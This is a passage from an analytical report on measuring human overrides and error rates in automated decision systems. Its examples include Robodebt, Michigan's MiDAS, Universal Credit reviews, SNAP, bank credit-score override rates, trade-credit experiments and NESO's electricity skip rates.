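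A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the screeners used good judgment, because random overrides would shrink it too, as in the earlier hiring example. Reversing a random third of the recommendations in each group would have cut a 20-point gap to about 7 points.

The evidence that Allegheny's screeners did better than chance comes from the interviews and the faulty scores. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found more mixed results when they examined how accurately the decisions predicted later outcomes. Accuracy is hard to judge here because removal from home depends partly on what county staff do after the call, and few people would accept it as a perfect measure of whether a child was in danger.

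### Robodebt and a year's income spread evenly

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with annual figures from the tax office. When it lacked better information, it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and calculated a debt from those averages.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. The tax office holds only her annual total of A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she correctly reported nothing. An officer with her payslips would see the mistake at once. Officers had often obtained such evidence from employers, but the online version of the scheme, introduced in 2016, relied largely on recipients to supply it. If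 they did not, the software could use the average.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. So its records were good enough to identify who had received the demands and what they had paid, which made refunds possible. Tracing these people was in effect the forward query described earlier, which starts from a faulty rule and finds the decisions that depended on it.

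It was impossible to tell from the records how many of those people had been overpaid. Some probably had been, but finding out how many would have required their earnings for each fortnight, which the department had never obtained in many cases. A complete log of the calculation would not have helped, because the missing earnings had never been entered into the system.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme used emails, briefings and legal advice to reconstruct how officials had approved the scheme (*Report*, 2023). In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised that the scheme's income averaging was inconsistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law. Records of individual debts would not have contained this history, so anyone investigating an unlawful rule also needs the policy files behind it.

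From 2017, appeals provided an earlier warning, as members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts based on averaged income. The department kept using averaging in other cases and did not challenge these decisions at the tribunal's next level, where hearings were public and rulings were published. The reversals concerned a rule that affected everyone whose income had been averaged, but an office that counted only successful challenges would have treated each one as an isolated mistake.

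### MiDAS with and without a person

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar error with MiDAS, a rule-based system it introduced in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' reports and employers' records, and it could spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who did not respond in time, perhaps because the notice went to an online account they no longer used, could receive a finding of fraud without any official considering the case. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015.

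The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gives the results separately for cases with and without human involvement:

| | Software alone | Some human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number wrong | 34,200 | 9,900 |

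An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had found that 93% were wrong. These figures are unusually useful because the agency reconsidered uncontested findings as well as those that claimants had appealed. Nearly half the findings were wrong even when a person had taken part, so a log entry confirming human involvement would have been a poor guarantee of accuracy.

The 41-percentage-point difference in error rates does not show how much people reduced errors, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and those with human involvement may have contained stronger evidence of fraud from the start. "Some human involvement" could mean anything from reading the claimant's explanation to carrying out a minor step. To measure the staff's contribution, investigators would have needed the recommendation each employee saw, the documents they opened and their decision.

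The published error rates cover only fraud findings. They exclude fraud the system missed and legitimate claims it did not flag, so they aren't enough to calculate its overall accuracy.

### Universal Credit reviews in 2026

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose claims for closer examination under the Targeted Case Review programme, and DWP staff decide whether to change a payment or close a claim.

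This arrangement is safer than Robodebt's, provided that staff really make the decisions. But being selected for review can be a burden, even for someone whose claim is correct. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, reports that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors. It also says earlier DWP tools disproportionately selected older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

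The 21% figure mainly measures how cases are chosen. It is not an override rate, because the model only selects claims for review, and an official who finds no error has not necessarily disagreed with the decision to review the claim. The figure also describes reviews in general, not the results of the new trial. The department could test whether the model helps by giving reviewers some claims chosen by the model and others chosen at random, without telling them which were which. If they found errors in 21% of the first set and 20% of the second, the model would be little better than random selection.

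The figure also depends on how carefully reviewers check. If they notice 70% of errors, a rate of 21% means that 30% of the claims they examine contain one. If they mistake unusual but valid claims for errors, the true share could be lower. A second review of a sample, including claims in which the first reviewer found nothing, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

A DWP spokesperson told IBTimes UK that Targeted Case Reviews had saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. The department also publishes annual estimates of fraud and error based on random samples of benefit claims, which could provide a baseline if both programmes counted errors in the same way. Neither the savings figure nor the annual estimates show how often reviewers missed an error or wrongly reduced a payment.

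The department says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. That could justify withholding details that would help people hide fraud, but the department could still publish the results of random re-reviews, the share of decisions reversed on appeal and differences in selection rates between groups. Dame Sarah Healey, its most senior civil servant, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. If the department published its expectations in advance, outsiders could judge the trial by the same standard.

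### Food-stamp errors and an existing second review

Marketplace, citing an investigation by Rebecca Plevin for Proof News, reports that US states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan food-stamp applications for mistakes before paying benefits. States face financial penalties if their programmes make too many payment errors.

The US food stamp program, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), already has a good measure of final decisions. Under its federal quality control system, state reviewers re-examine a random sample of cases each month, and federal reviewers check some of their work. The US Department of Agriculture publishes the resulting payment error rates. The national rate for the 2024 fiscal year was 10.93% of benefits paid, adding overpayments and underpayments together. Most of these errors are not fraud, and many are mistakes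 by claimants or officials.

A state could use this sample to evaluate its AI tool if it added to each case's record whether the software scanned the case and what caseworkers did with any warning. The published error rate does not include this information. Suppose reviewers find 100 payment errors, of which the software missed 70 and caseworkers dismissed warnings about the other 30. Training caseworkers to take warnings more seriously could prevent at most 30 of those errors, and would probably lead them to act on more false warnings.

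The sample would still leave out errors that caseworkers corrected before payment. To calculate a catch rate, a state would also have to count those corrections and have someone confirm that each one fixed a real error.

A state could lower the payment error rate that determines its penalties by rejecting doubtful applications, including some from families who qualify, because the rate covers only households that receive benefits. The government measures wrongful denials separately. If software flags an application over a small difference in income, a caseworker under pressure may find it safer to refuse the application than to resolve the difference. States should publish the results for denials alongside the payment error rate, with separate figures for cases with and without an AI warning.

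### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The figures from these programmes look comparable because most are percentages attached to some kind of review, but each has a different denominator:

| Programme | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | 0.58% | Share of all recommended profiles that counsellors changed in the first six months |
| Allegheny County | About one-third | Share of scores with which staff disagreed |
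| MiDAS | 44% | Share of fraud findings with some human involvement that were wrong |
| Universal Credit | 21% | Share of reviews that identified a payment error |
| SNAP | 10.93% | Share of benefit value paid incorrectly, in either direction |

The Polish and American override figures measure different things. A Polish counsellor received one of three profiles and could change it, while an Allegheny screener usually received a score, so a researcher had to decide which decisions counted as disagreement. The Polish counsellor also entered many of the questionnaire answers that determined the profile, whereas the Allegheny model used existing county records. If Polish job centres had filled in the questionnaire automatically, counsellors might have overridden more profiles without exercising any more judgment.

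In all these programmes, the software often lacked the fact that could expose a mistake, such as a person's homelessness, a caller's allegation or the fortnight in which someone earned her wages. Allegheny's screeners had that information and a recognised role in weighing it. Polish counsellors often heard it but had no suitable answer to tick, and Robodebt could calculate a debt without anyone obtaining it. For the British and American systems, a useful early check would be to sample flagged claims and count how many reviewers consulted evidence that the model had not used.

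## Lending and other financial decisions

Lenders have counted overrides for far longer than benefit offices have, because a loan officer who ignores a credit score can cost the bank money. The usual software scores applicants on facts such as past repayments and current debts, and the bank approves those who reach a cut-off. Such models were already more than fifty years old in 1997, according to *Credit Scoring Models*, guidance issued that year by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The OCC withdrew this guidance in April 2026, but its definitions remain useful.

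### Approving below the cut-off and refusing above it

A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off. A high-side override refuses an applicant who scored above it. The OCC recommended a separate rate for each:

low-side override rate = applicants approved below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

high-side override rate = applicants refused above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

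The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank supervisor, has an examiners' manual with the same two formulas. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, also lists a combined rate, which divides all overrides by all applicants. Suppose a bank with a cut-off of 210 receives 10,000 applications:

| | Score of 210 or more | Score below 210 |
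|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Software recommends | Approve | Refuse |
| Overrides | 300 refused | 400 approved |
| Override rate | 5% (high-side) | 10% (low-side) |

The combined override rate is 7%. It would also be 7% if officers had refused 700 people with good scores and approved nobody with a bad one, but the bank would then be turning away business instead of taking on risk.

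Some banks use a band instead of a single cut-off. They might send everyone who scores between 190 and 210 to an analyst and leave these applicants out of the override figures. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 applicants below 210 fall in this band, and they account for 340 of the 400 approvals. Excluding them reduces the low-side override rate from 10% to 2%, or 60 out of 3,000. The OCC called this exclusion inappropriate and recommended measuring from the top of the band, because a bank needs to know how well the score works for marginal applicants. If the software makes no recommendation inside the band, the analyst has nothing to override, so it would be clearer to publish the band's approval and default rates separately.

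### What repayments can test

When loan officers approve applicants who scored below the cut-off, known as low-side overrides, the bank can see how many of them default. Suppose the score predicted that 12% of 400 such applicants would default, but only 28, or 7%, do. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the officers probably chose applicants who were better risks than their scores indicated.

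The loans may still have been a mistake. If the bank set its cut-off to exclude anyone with more than a 6% risk of default, these borrowers may be riskier as a group than it wanted. The bank can't yet tell, because with only 400 loans the true default rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 10%. It may also have to wait 18 to 24 months for the borrowers' creditworthiness to become apparent, according to the OCC.

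For this comparison, the bank has to code each override in its records and keep the code. The FDIC tells examiners to check whether banks remove or change these codes in ways that distort the results. For example, a bank might delete the code once a borrower's score rises above the cut-off. That would remove the best borrowers from the group and make overrides look worse than they were.

High-side overrides leave no repayments to observe because the applicants were refused loans. Model builders have the same difficulty and often use reject inference, a set of assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed. The FDIC explains that lending to these applicants just to improve a model would cost too much.

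Reject inference can't settle whether the officers were right, because the result depends on what the bank assumes about the 300 applicants they refused. Most of the refusals look mistaken if the bank assumes that these applicants would have repaid as their scores predicted, but the refusals look sensible if it assumes that the officers had noticed real dangers. To test these assumptions, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its officers wanted to refuse. It could also look up how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but only for those who got a loan elsewhere.

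A bank can at least check the reasons its officers give for overrides. The FDIC says high-side overrides usually occur because management learns something unfavourable about the applicant. If an officer wrote that an applicant had lost her job, a colleague can find out whether that was true.

### Reasons for overriding and limits on the rate

The OCC sorted overrides into three groups. Policy overrides follow a special rule that management has set for certain applications. Informational overrides rest on facts missing from the model, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". The OCC expected banks to count each group separately and measure how the loans in each group performed.

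The categories matter for accountability as well as profit. An officer who follows a manager's instruction to refuse every applicant from a certain trade produces many overrides without judging anyone individually. Only the informational and intuitive categories contain evidence of an officer's own judgment, and of these, informational overrides alone include a stated fact that someone else can verify.

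Neither manual sets a maximum override rate. The OCC told banks to set their own, and noted that companies selling scoring models usually suggested a reasonable level in the model's handbook. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, repeats a rumour that OCC examiners looked for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. The site adds that this figure was not in the written procedures, so the rumour is weak evidence of a real threshold.

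The FDIC treats both very high and very low numbers of exceptions as warning signs. If officers approve many applicants below the cut-off, the bank might as well have no cut-off. For very low numbers, the FDIC points to vague lending policies rather than rubber-stamping, which is the usual suspicion. A bank may have no exceptions because hardly any loan could break its policy. A welfare office could have the same problem if its rules let officials justify almost any outcome.

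The OCC also described a way to look for discrimination in overrides. Examiners could compare applicants from a protected group whom the bank had refused with applicants outside the group who had similar scores but whom the bank had approved through an override. If a white applicant with a score of 205 got a loan because of his savings, a Black applicant with the same score and similar savings should have got one too. This is a better test than comparing each group's override rate, because it compares applicants whose scores are roughly the same.

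### A slider for adjusting the credit line

The largest field experiment on lenders' discretion concerns trade credit, in which a company delivers goods to another business and lets it pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 of these lenders, which had nearly 500,000 borrowers between them. The researchers worked with Credit2B, whose neural network scores each borrower from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line. A journal published the study in 2020 as *Machine plus man*.

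On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider, set to the recommended credit line. They could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive" if they had information that wasn't in the model. The other half still saw only a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, but many employers limited the size of the change or required a senior manager's approval. The researchers measured the gap between the recommended credit line and what the customer owed. If the model recommends $50,000 and the customer owes $30,000, the gap is 40%. The average gap was 62%, and it grew by 18% more among lenders who had the slider. A gap would also appear if a customer ordered less, but random assignment should make that about equally common in both groups.

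The lenders did not increase their total lending. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving credit towards borrowers with lower scores. Over the next two months, their loans performed better on average than those of the other group, but the result depended on the borrower:

| Borrowers | Result for lenders with the slider, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Private companies with no social media accounts | Credit risk improved more |
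| Private companies with social media accounts | No detectable difference |
| Public companies | No detectable difference |
| Companies for which many lenders competed | Credit risk became worse, but future orders increased more |

The model had little information about private companies with no online presence, so a lender who had dealt with one was more likely to know something useful. For companies with published accounts or social media pages, the model's data may already have included most of what the lender knew. Lenders had also written comments more often about the borrowers whose credit lines they changed most.

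The result for contested borrowers shows why judging an override by default rates alone can be misleading. A supplier may knowingly accept a greater risk of late payment to win a customer's next order, while the model predicts only whether the customer will pay on time. To judge this kind of override, the supplier would also have to count the profit from the extra sales.

There are several reasons for caution. One of the two performance measures was the borrower's later credit score, which Credit2B itself produced, so the study partly used the model's own output to evaluate decisions to depart from the model. The other measure, actual payment behaviour, avoids this problem. Two months is also too short to observe many serious failures. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board, as the paper discloses. Trade credit, which usually carries no interest, may also be a poor guide to mortgages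 or personal loans.

Credit2B did not save the slider's movements during the experiment, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. Moving the slider also changed the credit report that many lenders had to file when they approved a loan. An auditor who later compared the loan with the report could therefore find that they matched even though the lender had overridden the model. To prevent this, a platform must store the model's original figure separately from the adjusted one.

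### Where loan officers add value

A person who does worse than a model when working alone may still improve on its recommendations. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm with simple, low-risk loans but much worse with risky and complicated ones.

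That pattern is a problem for banks that automate easy cases and send hard ones to staff. But the experiment compared two separate ways of underwriting and did not test officers who could see the algorithm's recommendation and override it, so it doesn't show that staff add nothing. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the interests of underwriters and lenders were more likely to conflict, so incentives may explain some of it.

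In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used data from a financial technology company whose loan officers make the final decision on small-business loans after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers contributed more to profits when decisions relied more on soft information, meaning facts that are hard to express as numbers, such as a shop owner's reputation with suppliers. They contributed less when they had stronger reasons to pursue their own interests. For instance, an officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans might use a customer's good character as an excuse to approve a bad loan.

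Encouraging officers to question the software may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, participants already rejected nearly half of the recommendations, without benefit. Advice to be more sceptical is therefore likely to help only if officers accept too many recommendations and have some basis for choosing which to reject.

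US mortgages offer a comparison on a much larger scale. Lenders commonly run an application through an automated underwriting system, which applies the criteria of a government-backed mortgage buyer or insurer, and then make their own decision. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), the economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used confidential data that included the automated recommendation and the lender's decision. Differences in recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in refusal rates between white and minority applicants. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data accounted for at least some of it.

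The recommendations did not use race, so they gave the researchers a baseline for the lenders' decisions. But the software took applicants' incomes from the application form, and a lender may refuse an applicant with a favourable recommendation because it can't verify her income. That refusal is a high-side override based on information the software did not have. A gap between groups is better evidence of unequal treatment if the researchers can check the lenders' reasons for refusal.

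### Traffic lights in German consumer credit

Bank staff can influence a loan long before they accept or reject a recommendation. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) traces how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The team, led by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders.

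The software combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score, usually from SCHUFA, and shows a traffic light. According to the interviewees, it follows fixed rules set by management and does not use machine learning. People take part at four main points:

| Stage | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| Application | A front-desk adviser helps the customer enter the right information |
| Green or red light | The adviser normally follows it, but staff can depart from it in special circumstances |
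| Yellow light | A risk analyst examines the case and decides largely independently |
| Case that does not fit the form | Staff can handle the application manually, outside the automated process |

One interviewee described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money was enough to live on until then, but the rating system would have treated him as having no income. An adviser who understood his situation could override the result. Another interviewee described an employee who manually processed a home loan for parents on parental leave.

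These are good reasons to involve a person, but the current measures could miss that involvement. A manual application has no recommendation, so it does not count towards the override rate. It may not appear in the software's log either. An auditor should therefore sample the bank's loan contracts and refusal letters, as with benefit decisions. The adviser's help with the form also does not count as an override, even if it changes the light from red to green.

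A bank could easily misread the yellow lights too. Suppose 10% of applications get a yellow light and the analysts approve half of them. None of these decisions is an override, because the software did not recommend an outcome. If management narrowed the range of scores that produce a yellow light, fewer people would get an independent review, but the override rate might hardly change.

Züger and colleagues also identified limits on staff at these points. Online forms often have no space for unusual facts, so an applicant without an adviser may be unable to explain a severance payment. Bonuses can push officers to lend more cautiously or to make more loans. Officers may avoid overrides if they fear serious consequences for a single bad loan.

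Many front-line staff did not understand the software well. They called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An officer who thinks the system has learned from thousands of similar customers may trust a red light that comes from one crude rule about monthly income.

Experience can also mislead officers. A business adviser described colleagues who refused a company because an earlier customer in the same industry had defaulted. A financial researcher described a bank that would reject a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even if everything else looked good. In the OCC's terms, such a rejection is an intuitive high-side override, the kind a bank is least able to check.

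The German staff appear to have had more authority than the Polish job-centre counsellors, because their banks openly expected them to handle unusual cases. The examples are good evidence of how a person can correct the software, but the study reports no override rates or loan outcomes. People who work in lending also have a reason to stress the value of their own judgment.

### Completeness in the record of securities orders

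The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a rare case in which regulators measure the quality of a very large audit trail. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2012, exchanges and brokers report each order for listed shares and options, along with every change, cancellation, transfer to another firm and trade. The rule defines the error rate as the share of reported events whose data do not fully and accurately match what happened in the market. The plan that put the rule into effect set an initial maximum error rate of 5%.

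Firms report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and correct errors by 8 a.m. on the third day after the trade, so a firm's error rate depends on when it is measured. If a firm reports a million events, 8,000 of them contain errors, and it corrects 7,500 in time, its rate falls from 0.8% to 0.05%. The initial rate reflects how well the firm's systems record events, while the corrected rate also reflects how well its staff repair mistakes. Even an error rate of 0.1% would leave 400 million faulty records on a day with 400 billion events.

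The feature that would be most useful in other audit trails is the matching of records between firms. When one broker sends an order to another, both must report it. If the receiving broker omits the order, the sender's record has no match, so the system can detect the omission. Auditors can therefore use one firm's reports as an independent count to measure the coverage of the other's.

Matching can't detect a customer's order that a broker accepts, never sends on and fails to report, because no other firm has a record to compare. The error rate also omits this order, since it counts only reported events. To find it, an examiner would have to look in the broker's own systems or ask the customer.

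Regulators built CAT to reconstruct market activity and investigate manipulation, not to test how people review recommendations. If software advises a trader to sell 10,000 shares and she sells only 2,000, a perfect CAT record would show an order for 2,000 shares, but not the advice or her reason for selling fewer. Her firm would have to keep those separately and link them to the order number.

### Tracing a bank's risk figures to their sources

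BCBS 239, a set of principles the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in January 2013, is the nearest thing to a provenance standard in banking. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many banks couldn't quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular company failed. Under the principles, banks should be able to produce such totals accurately, completely and on time, even in a crisis. To do this, a bank has to know which systems its figures came from.

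The largest banks were supposed to comply by January 2016. In November 2023, the Committee reported that only two of the 31 global banks it assessed fully complied with all the principles, and that no principle was fully in place at every bank. These findings are supervisors' ratings and don't measure the share of figures that someone could trace. A bank that falls short on one principle counts as not fully compliant, as does one that fails most of them, so the other 29 banks may still have been able to trace some of their data.

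Tracing data seems to be difficult even for large, closely supervised institutions. Banks often grow by buying other banks, and each purchase can add another set of customer numbers and account systems. If an override code disappears when a loan moves from the application system to the accounts, the bank can no longer compare defaults on overridden loans with those on other loans.

BCBS 239 mainly concerns totals across a bank, and it was not designed to test the review of AI advice either. A bank could report its total lending to restaurants accurately and still be unable to explain why an officer refused a loan to one restaurant owner. The experimental loan explanations based on PROV, by contrast, traced individual applications.

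### What supervisors expect in 2026

In the United States, federal guidance on models became less detailed in 2026. On 17 April, the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had issued in 2011 and the FDIC had adopted in 2017. In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scores, including the formulas for overrides.

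The new guidance covers statistical models and most machine learning. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call new and rapidly evolving. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A simple rule-based traffic-light indicator might fall outside the guidance, although the credit score it uses would probably be covered. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

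The agencies recommend comparing a model's predictions with actual results, monitoring it over time and having experts with enough independence and influence examine and challenge the model as a whole. The guidance's sections on using, validating and monitoring models don't cover how often loan officers override a model or how the resulting loans perform. The Federal Reserve says banks will not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance, though supervisors can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

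A US bank that lets a language model recommend loan decisions has to work out its own controls. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits discrimination in lending, whether a person or a model makes the decision. A bank that stopped tracking overrides would find it harder to defend itself against a claim that its officers made exceptions mainly for white applicants.

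The European Union is moving towards more specific rights for borrowers. Under its 2023 consumer credit directive, national rules must apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the directive allows the consumer to request an explanation of the assessment from the lender, express a point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The Court of Justice has also strengthened the right to an explanation under the GDPR. According to Züger and colleagues, it ruled in case C-203/22 that people must be able to understand which of their data an automated decision used, and how.

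To meet such a request, a lender needs to know what data the software received and what the officer did with the result. The directive does not set an override rate or a minimum time for the review, so a lender could still answer by quickly confirming its first decision. But the requests could give banks some evidence about high-side overrides, in which officers refuse applicants who scored above the cut-off. Banks can't test these refusals through repayments. If reviewers reversed many of them, the bank would have reason to question its officers' judgment. It would still have no such evidence about refused applicants who never asked for a review.

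## Electricity dispatch and energy subsidies

An electricity control room has no time to review a decision a second time, as a bank can when a borrower asks. In June 2026, engineers in Great Britain's control room took more than 200,000 actions to balance the system, or about one every 13 seconds, according to Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. Dyke directs system operations at the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the control room. Unlike any lender or benefit office described so far, NESO publishes data every working day on how often its engineers pass over a cheaper option.

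### How the control room chooses

Power stations, batteries and large consumers trade electricity in advance. An hour before delivery, each tells the National Energy System Operator (NESO) how much it expects to produce or use in a given half-hour. It also submits "offers", its prices for producing more or using less, and "bids", its prices for producing less or using more. *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026), a paper by the energy regulator Ofgem, describes this market, called the Balancing Mechanism. NESO can rank the available actions by price, and its engineers decide which to accept.

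In December 2023 NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform, an optimiser that can send hundreds of dispatch instructions with one command. NESO's *Skip rates* says engineers use it only for batteries and small units, although NESO expects it to replace older systems by 2027. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily number of battery instructions rose by 1,347% and the energy involved by 425%, so the average instruction involved much less energy.

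A skip occurs when the control room instructs a more expensive unit while a cheaper one is available. NESO's *Skip Rates Behind Active Thermal Constraints* (2026) illustrates this with nine units that each provide 1 MWh, at prices from £1 to £9. Engineers cannot reach the units at £5 and £7 in time, and they accept the ones at £1, £4, £6 and £8. The cheapest 4 MWh would have come from the units at £1, £2, £3 and £4. The engineers skipped the units at £2 and £3, which is 2 MWh or a skip rate of 50%, and paid £9 more than necessary.

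The skip rate only approximates an override rate. A program works out the cheapest combination afterwards, so the engineer may never have seen it as a recommendation. If the Open Balancing Platform chooses an expensive battery and the engineer sends the instruction unchanged, that counts as a skip even though nobody overrode the software. An engineer can also override the platform without causing a skip, by replacing its choice with a cheaper unit. To calculate an override rate, an auditor would need a record of what the software proposed each time and what the engineer sent.

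NESO has a research project to improve the advice its engineers receive and to increase agreement between the engineers and their support tools. Greater agreement would help only if the advice is good.

### Two rates and six stages of exclusions

NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) describes a method NESO developed with the consultancy LCP Delta. The method divides the day into five-minute windows and treats bids and offers separately. For each window, it adds up the energy the engineers accepted, finds the cheapest units that could have supplied it, and counts any energy the engineers did not take from those units as skipped.

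Price is not the only thing that determines whether a unit was usable, so the method removes units in stages:

| Stage | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ranks all units by price alone |
| 1 | Removes offers from wind farms, which can't produce more on request |
| 2 | Removes units that would overload a busy part of the network, and units that need very long notice; labels the actions that relieved the overload as "system actions" |
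| 3 | Treats actions that the control room itself flagged as system actions in the same way |
| 4 | Removes actions that would reverse an instruction already given |
| 5 | Removes units that need 31 minutes or more to respond, and pumped-storage plants that would have to switch directly between pumping and generating |

NESO later added a sixth stage for units that engineers hold ready to stabilise the grid's frequency.

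It publishes two rates, which share a numerator:

all-actions rate = skipped energy ÷ all energy accepted

post-system-action rate = skipped energy ÷ energy accepted to balance supply and demand

If engineers in the earlier example had also accepted 12 MWh to relieve an overloaded line, the post-system-action rate would still be 2/4, or 50%, but the all-actions rate would be 2/16, or 12.5%. Modo Energy's *Skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism* (2025), an analysis by a company that sells data on batteries, reports a similar gap for 1 January to 17 March 2025. System actions made up 85% of accepted bids at stage 2, and the skip rate for bids was 9% by the all-actions measure and 59% by the post-system-action measure. As with override rates, the choice of denominator can make the same decisions look excellent or poor.

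The lower figure also rests on the generous assumption that every system action was correctly chosen. If an engineer relieves an overload with an unnecessarily expensive unit, the method records no skip. At stage 3, the method also relies on the control room's own flags to identify system actions, so an independent auditor would want to check a sample of those flags.

NESO publishes a reason for each exclusion alongside the rates, such as "long notice" for a unit that responds too slowly. A unit can have several reasons at once (NESO, 2025). A program assigns these codes by applying the rules above, so they explain why the method left a unit out, not why an engineer preferred a more expensive one. In this respect they differ from the reasons a loan officer records for an override. Modo Energy made the same criticism of the method in 2025.

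Another difficulty is that the method judges each five-minute window alone. Suppose a battery offers energy at £80 per MWh at four o'clock, when gas costs £90. An engineer who expects to pay £200 at six o'clock may use gas first and save the battery, spending an extra £10 per MWh at four to avoid an extra £120 at six. The method records a skip at four but doesn't count the saving at six. The original method also ignored how much energy a battery had left, so it could count an almost empty battery as skipped.

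### What one exclusion did to the battery rate

Stage 2, which allows for the network and for system actions, had the largest effect on batteries in Modo Energy's data. On the all-actions measure, the battery rate for bids was 82% after stage 1 and 38% after stage 2. Skipped battery energy, for bids and offers together, fell from 637 GWh to 243 GWh, a reduction of more than 60% in the apparent neglect of cheap batteries.

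The post-system-action rate for the same bids was still 61%. The all-actions rate was lower, at 38%, because it also includes the instructions that engineers gave batteries for system reasons and counts all of them as correct. A storage company could therefore accurately report 82%, 61% or 38% for the same weeks, depending on the measure it used.

Outsiders can't fully check which figure is fairest. Stage 2 depends on how much power was flowing across each part of the network and on the safe limit, but NESO does not publish these inputs, citing their sensitivity and the law on energy-market information. The provenance chain is therefore incomplete, because the published files show that a unit was "behind a constraint" but not the flow that put it there.

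NESO has also revised the data. In May 2025 it corrected how it treated the most expensive units needed in each window, which raised skipped energy by about 3% for offers and 1% for bids. In November 2025 it reissued all the files again to fix an error in how it excluded slow-starting units, according to the accompanying notes (NESO, 2026). Modo Energy had calculated a post-system-action rate of 56% for early 2025, while NESO now gives 43%, 41% and 38% for January, February and March. The revisions may explain part of that difference. Anyone comparing skip rates needs to know the data version as well as the stage.

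### The fall in 2026 and the rise in July

ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that the average battery skip rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, a drop of 11 percentage points, or about 22%. It also reports that rates for all technologies were "9% lower", which could mean either 9 percentage points or a 9% relative drop.

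Monthly figures settle the question. Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, a presentation by NESO staff, give the rates for the first five months:

| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% |

The simple average fell by 10.4 percentage points, from 40.6% to 30.2%, a relative fall of about a quarter. A relative fall of 9% would have left the 2026 average near 37%. The "9%" must therefore mean percentage points, and it suggests that June improved less than the earlier months.

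NESO set a target of 30% for the average skip rate from January to June 2026, on the post-system-action measure at stage 5. Dyke (2026) announced it in *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, a letter dated 19 February, seven weeks into the period. The rate had already reached 32% by December, so meeting the target required only a small further improvement. Given the figures for the first five months, a June rate of 29% or lower would have met the target on a simple average.

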